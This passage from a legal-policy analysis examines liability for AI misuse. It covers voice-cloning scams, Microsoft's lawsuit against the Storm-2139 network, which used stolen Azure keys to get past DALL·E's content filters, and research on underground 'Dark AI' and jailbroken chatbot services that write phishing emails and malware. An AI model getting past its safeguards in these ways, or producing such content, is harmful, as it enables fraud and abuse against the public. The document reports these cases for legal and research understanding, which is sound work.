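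The FTC has not adopted the proposal. On 24 September 2026 it separately asked for comments on whether to update the existing rule, or take other action, to address ad-optimisation practices that may further impersonation scams. Ad platforms optimise by showing ads to the people most likely to respond, and for a scam those may be the people most likely to fall for it. Addressing those practices could reduce fake investment ads that use a celebrity's cloned voice, but it would do little about scam calls to grandparents and would not require Speechify to check who owns a voice.

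### Can missing safeguards replace advertising as evidence?

In copyright law, missing safeguards cannot establish liability on their own, because *Grokster* and *Cox* require proof of intent. Missing safeguards are poor evidence of intent, since a company may leave them out to save money or to avoid annoying honest customers.

An unfairness claim is more promising because the FTC does not have to prove intent. Brookman relies on the agency's case against Qchex, a website that let customers create cheques drawn on any bank account without properly checking that they controlled it. Many people have good reasons to write cheques, and the case did not depend on any advertisement inviting fraud. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held the operator liable for its own unfair practice. The agency's claims against the stalkerware seller Retina-X followed similar reasoning, though the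 company settled.

Qchex is the best precedent for a case against Speechify, but the evidence against Qchex was much stronger. Customers had drawn more than $400 million in cheques on accounts that Qchex later froze for fraud, and the company did too little about the complaints it kept receiving. The verification it lacked was also easier to define, since hardly anyone has a good reason to draw on a stranger's bank account, while an audiobook producer may have good reasons to clone another person's voice.

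Brookman argues that companies have a duty to take cost-effective precautions, not that they should be liable whenever a customer commits fraud. In his view, the duty grows with the likely harm and with how easy the design makes misuse. That seems a sensible standard for voice cloning. It would not require a perfect filter, but a company would struggle to defend displaying a consent script and then accepting a recording of something else.

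An unfairness case can therefore rest on missing safeguards instead of advertising, but it still needs evidence that people were harmed. Missing safeguards also make that evidence harder to find. If a company does not watermark its audio or keep records that identify its customers, a woman who sent $5,000 to a scammer imitating her grandson will probably never learn which product cloned his voice.

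## Services that sell access to jailbroken AI models

Speechify sells a product with weak checks on misuse, while other sellers offer access to AI models specifically because they lack those checks. These models will do what their developers forbid, such as making sexual images of a celebrity or writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Some of the sellers' ads name the crime outright because they target people who already want to commit it.

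Some sellers run an open model that has no safeguards. Others resell access to a commercial model along with a way around its safeguards, using either an account they pay for or a stolen one. A stolen account lowers the seller's costs, but it also gives the AI company and the account's owner grounds to sue. Microsoft brought such a lawsuit in December 2024.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

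Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service lets business customers use OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Each customer has a secret key that works like a password and identifies which account to bill. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that outsiders were using customers' keys to make images it prohibits. They had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and made thousands of harmful images.

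Microsoft filed the lawsuit on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). It sued ten people, whom it could not yet identify, in a federal court in Virginia. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) reports that the court kept the complaint sealed until mid-January. On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

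Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. In Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the company divides its members into three groups:

- **Creators** wrote the software.
- **Providers** adapted it and supplied it to customers, often with several levels of service and price.
- **Users** made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

The providers allegedly sold access to the models through other people's accounts, with detailed instructions for making forbidden content. A public web page offered the software to any visitor. The instructions are the clearest sign of how the network promoted its service, since tutorials advertise what a service can do. But Microsoft quotes no slogans and lists no prices in the amended complaint. One email to its lawyers described a website that sold Azure keys and a service with more than 3,500 users. That number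 may not be reliable, because Microsoft says several of the emails came from suspected members trying to blame each other.

### Seven claims and the stolen keys

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law | The defendants used its computers without authorisation |
| Section 1201(a)(1), on breaking digital locks | They used stolen keys to get past the controls on its copyrighted software |
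| Section 1201(a)(2), on supplying tools that break locks | They supplied technology "primarily designed" to get past those controls |
| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Their images carried hidden data that named Microsoft as the source |
| RICO, the federal racketeering law | They ran an enterprise that repeatedly committed wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials |
| Trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's property | They used its computers without permission and burdened them |
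| Interference with contracts | They drained accounts that its customers had paid for |

Microsoft could win on every one of these claims without showing the court an advertisement. Six depend on the stolen keys or the unauthorised access, and the trademark claim depends on the data in the images. Microsoft even sued three users who, as far as it could tell, had made nothing it prohibits, and who may only have wanted a free image generator.

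Advertising could have mattered most to the claim under section 1201(a)(2), which bans tools primarily designed to circumvent access controls and also tools marketed for that purpose. The providers' instructions might have met the marketing test, but Microsoft relied on the design test, probably because it could show what the software did.

The case would be much weaker against a seller who opened and paid for their own Azure account, found a way around the content filters and rented out the access. That seller would be breaking Microsoft's terms, but would have permission to use the computers and would not have run up charges on anyone else's account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by misusing a database he was allowed to search.

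Microsoft could sue that seller for breach of contract. It could also repeat its argument that getting around a content filter breaks a digital lock, because doing so opens otherwise closed parts of the software. This argument is weaker than the one about stolen keys, since a filter mainly controls what customers can make rather than whether they can use the software. If a court accepted it, section 1201 would already prohibit many jailbreaking tools, and the marketing test would apply to sellers who advertised them.

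The claims also determine who would benefit from a judgment. Microsoft wants damages for itself, including $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, for a total of at least $500,000 to $6.25 million. The celebrities in the images are not plaintiffs, so a judgment would help them only by stopping the network.

### The outcome by late 2026

The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Members of the network started blaming each other online, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign law enforcement.

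No final judgment, arrest or sentence appears to have been announced by late 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations, calls the network FizzDogg and says the seizure cut off its revenue. It also mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases, so Microsoft would probably have reported any arrests or sentences in this one.

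The seizure may have done less than Microsoft's earlier replacement of the stolen keys. Microsoft says the defendants would otherwise have kept using those keys after September 2024, about three months before it sued. But new Azure keys did not protect the other AI companies that the network allegedly targeted, including Google. Closing the website could disrupt sales of access to all of the companies' services. The defendants abroad could ignore an order to pay damages, as foreign nudify sellers can, but they could not protect their web addresses as easily, because the addresses ended in .org and .net and the companies that manage such addresses are based in Virginia.

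### What underground sellers promised in 2023

Microsoft's case shows how one network operated but provides little evidence about the wider market. For *Malla*, the first systematic study of malicious services built on language models, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised such services, covering 14 products. The models behind them are now obsolete, so the study's test results are mainly of historical interest.

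Most of the sellers offered malicious code, and many also offered phishing emails or scam websites. Prices ranged from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month. One seller claimed its product was cheaper and better than WormGPT, the best known of the services, which cost €109 a month. Despite extensive press coverage, WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses received only $28,325 between July and September 2023, equal to about 240 monthly subscriptions.

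The researchers obtained nine of the 14 products and tested them with 31 requests taken from the sellers' ads, submitting each request to each service three times. When asked for malicious code, the best service succeeded 67 percent of the time and the worst 5 percent, where success meant producing usable code that antivirus software missed. Price was a poor guide to quality, since a service that cost $120 a month succeeded 19 percent of the time and one that cost $10 succeeded 52 percent of the time.

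Some ads showed the services writing attacks on specific, publicly known security flaws. Lin and colleagues set up a system with two of those flaws and ran 22 of the attack programs on it, but none worked. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78 percent of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69 percent of older phishing emails written without AI.

Some sellers cheated their customers. The researchers bought seven products, but three other sellers, including WormGPT's, took their cryptocurrency and never provided access. Other buyers reported the same experience with WormGPT, so part of its revenue may have come from people who got nothing.

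False-advertising law applies well to sellers of fake services, because the buyer is the victim. But someone who tried to buy ransomware is unlikely to complain to the FTC. Because some services are fake, an ad is also weak evidence that a dangerous tool exists. If the seller never supplies anything, customers can't commit crimes with the service, so the seller can't be secondarily liable for them.

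### Falling interest and the trade in accounts

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, followed the market for longer, using an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They analysed 97,895 discussions about AI from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 closely, and later added data up to July 2026.

Until late 2024, sellers advertised what Hughes and colleagues call "Dark AI" on most of the major forums. An ad from early 2023 offered an alternative to ChatGPT "that lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". (The researchers altered the wording of posts to protect the people who wrote them.) Many forum members asked for free access to such tools, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. People claiming to be the developers of one well-known service admitted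 that it was just "an unrestricted ChatGPT". Discussion of these products has declined since early 2024, and forum members now talk more about jailbreaking mainstream models.

The researchers did not test the tools, and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason not to post about it. The researchers argue that a working product would still have left more traces, because it would bring its seller customers and status. This argument is persuasive for ordinary forum members but less so for professional groups, which may not discuss their work on forums at all.

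Forum users also actively trade accounts for mainstream chatbots. Some buyers have reached their usage limits and want a premium account cheaply. In the first half of 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable rise in scams, which generally involved fake offers of access to Anthropic's Claude or upgrades to its "Max" plan.

Other sellers have real access to offer, as Microsoft says Storm-2139's providers did. Selling a stolen account is unlawful even if the ad offers a cheap account without mentioning hacking and the buyer only wants help with legitimate programming. The ad may also be a crime. Section 1029 of Title 18 prohibits soliciting someone, with intent to defraud, to offer an "access device" without its issuer's permission. That term includes codes and other means of using an account, so it could plausibly cover a stolen key.

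### What "uncensored" means in an ad

Many sellers say only that their model is "uncensored", which suggests that it rarely refuses requests but doesn't show what the seller expects customers to ask for. A novelist might want such a model to write a violent scene, and a security specialist to examine malicious code. WhiteRabbitNeo, an AI product for security testing, has lawful customers, but Hughes and colleagues also found people asking for free access to it on cybercrime forums.

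In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used software to identify 11,598 uncensored models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They checked 84 of these by hand, and all were correctly classified. Users had downloaded 25 of the models more than a million times each.

Those numbers are weak evidence of crime, because the researchers count any model without proper filters and safeguards as uncensored. The most downloaded of these models, at over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that the French company Mistral released for developers to build on.

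Lin and colleagues also searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web apps that used uncensored models, compared with only 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Some of the apps offered erotic role-play or unrestricted chat, and others helped with hacking. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If only a tenth of its users paid that much, the app would earn about $28,000 a month, roughly what WormGPT earned in two months.

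| Advertised feature | What it suggests about the seller | What a case would still need |
|---|---|---|
| An uncensored model | Customers will meet few refusals | Other evidence that the seller wanted customers to break the law |
| A model that writes phishing emails | The seller expects customers to commit fraud | Usually, proof that a customer did |
| A premium account at half price | The account may be stolen | Proof of where it came from |

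Under the inducement rule from *Grokster*, an offer to write phishing emails would be strong evidence of the seller's purpose. Calling a model "uncensored" would be weak evidence on its own, much like the name of Grok's "Spicy" mode, but stronger evidence if the seller also published a tutorial on defrauding people.

Platforms would make many mistakes if they removed every tool with a suspicious description. In their earlier study, Lin and colleagues searched Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where people share customised chatbots, and used a classifier to flag 571 chatbots whose titles, descriptions or other visible text looked suspicious. Only 198 of these, or 35 percent, produced usable malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages when tested. The classifier was designed to detect "not safe for work" text, so it probably flagged many sexual role-play bots that had nothing to do with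 hacking. A better classifier would make fewer mistakes, but the platform would still need to test the chatbots it flagged.

### Ads on hidden forums

Sellers whose ads name the crime often advertise where regulators can do little to stop them. Five of the nine markets in the 2023 data could be reached only through Tor, software that hides who is running or visiting a site. Sellers there use pseudonyms and take cryptocurrency, so a regulator has nobody to send a warning letter to and no bank to contact. Twenty-four of the 25 listings that Lin and colleagues found were still up in March 2024.

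The ad becomes much more useful after an arrest. If prosecutors can connect the defendant to the forum account, the ad shows what the seller promised and when. They could use it to prove that the seller intended the misuse, as they did with StealthGenie's website. But investigators first have to find the seller, and the ad may not help. Microsoft discovered Storm-2139 because someone was misusing its customers' keys, and it identified the four named defendants only after filing the lawsuit.

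Before an arrest, investigators may have more success with the ordinary companies a seller relies on. Storm-2139 used Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud service. In 2023, some sellers of malicious chatbots had storefronts on the public web, including one hosted by Netlify, which also hosts many lawful sites. A host that sees an offer to write phishing emails can close the account under its own rules without waiting for a court.

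Reporting a malicious chatbot gets it removed only if the platform acts. Lin and colleagues reported 198 malicious chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT in late 2023, but 70 percent of those on Poe and 86 percent of those on FlowGPT were still available in March 2024. WormGPT's seller announced that the project was closing because of media pressure, but its storefront was still online in June 2024.
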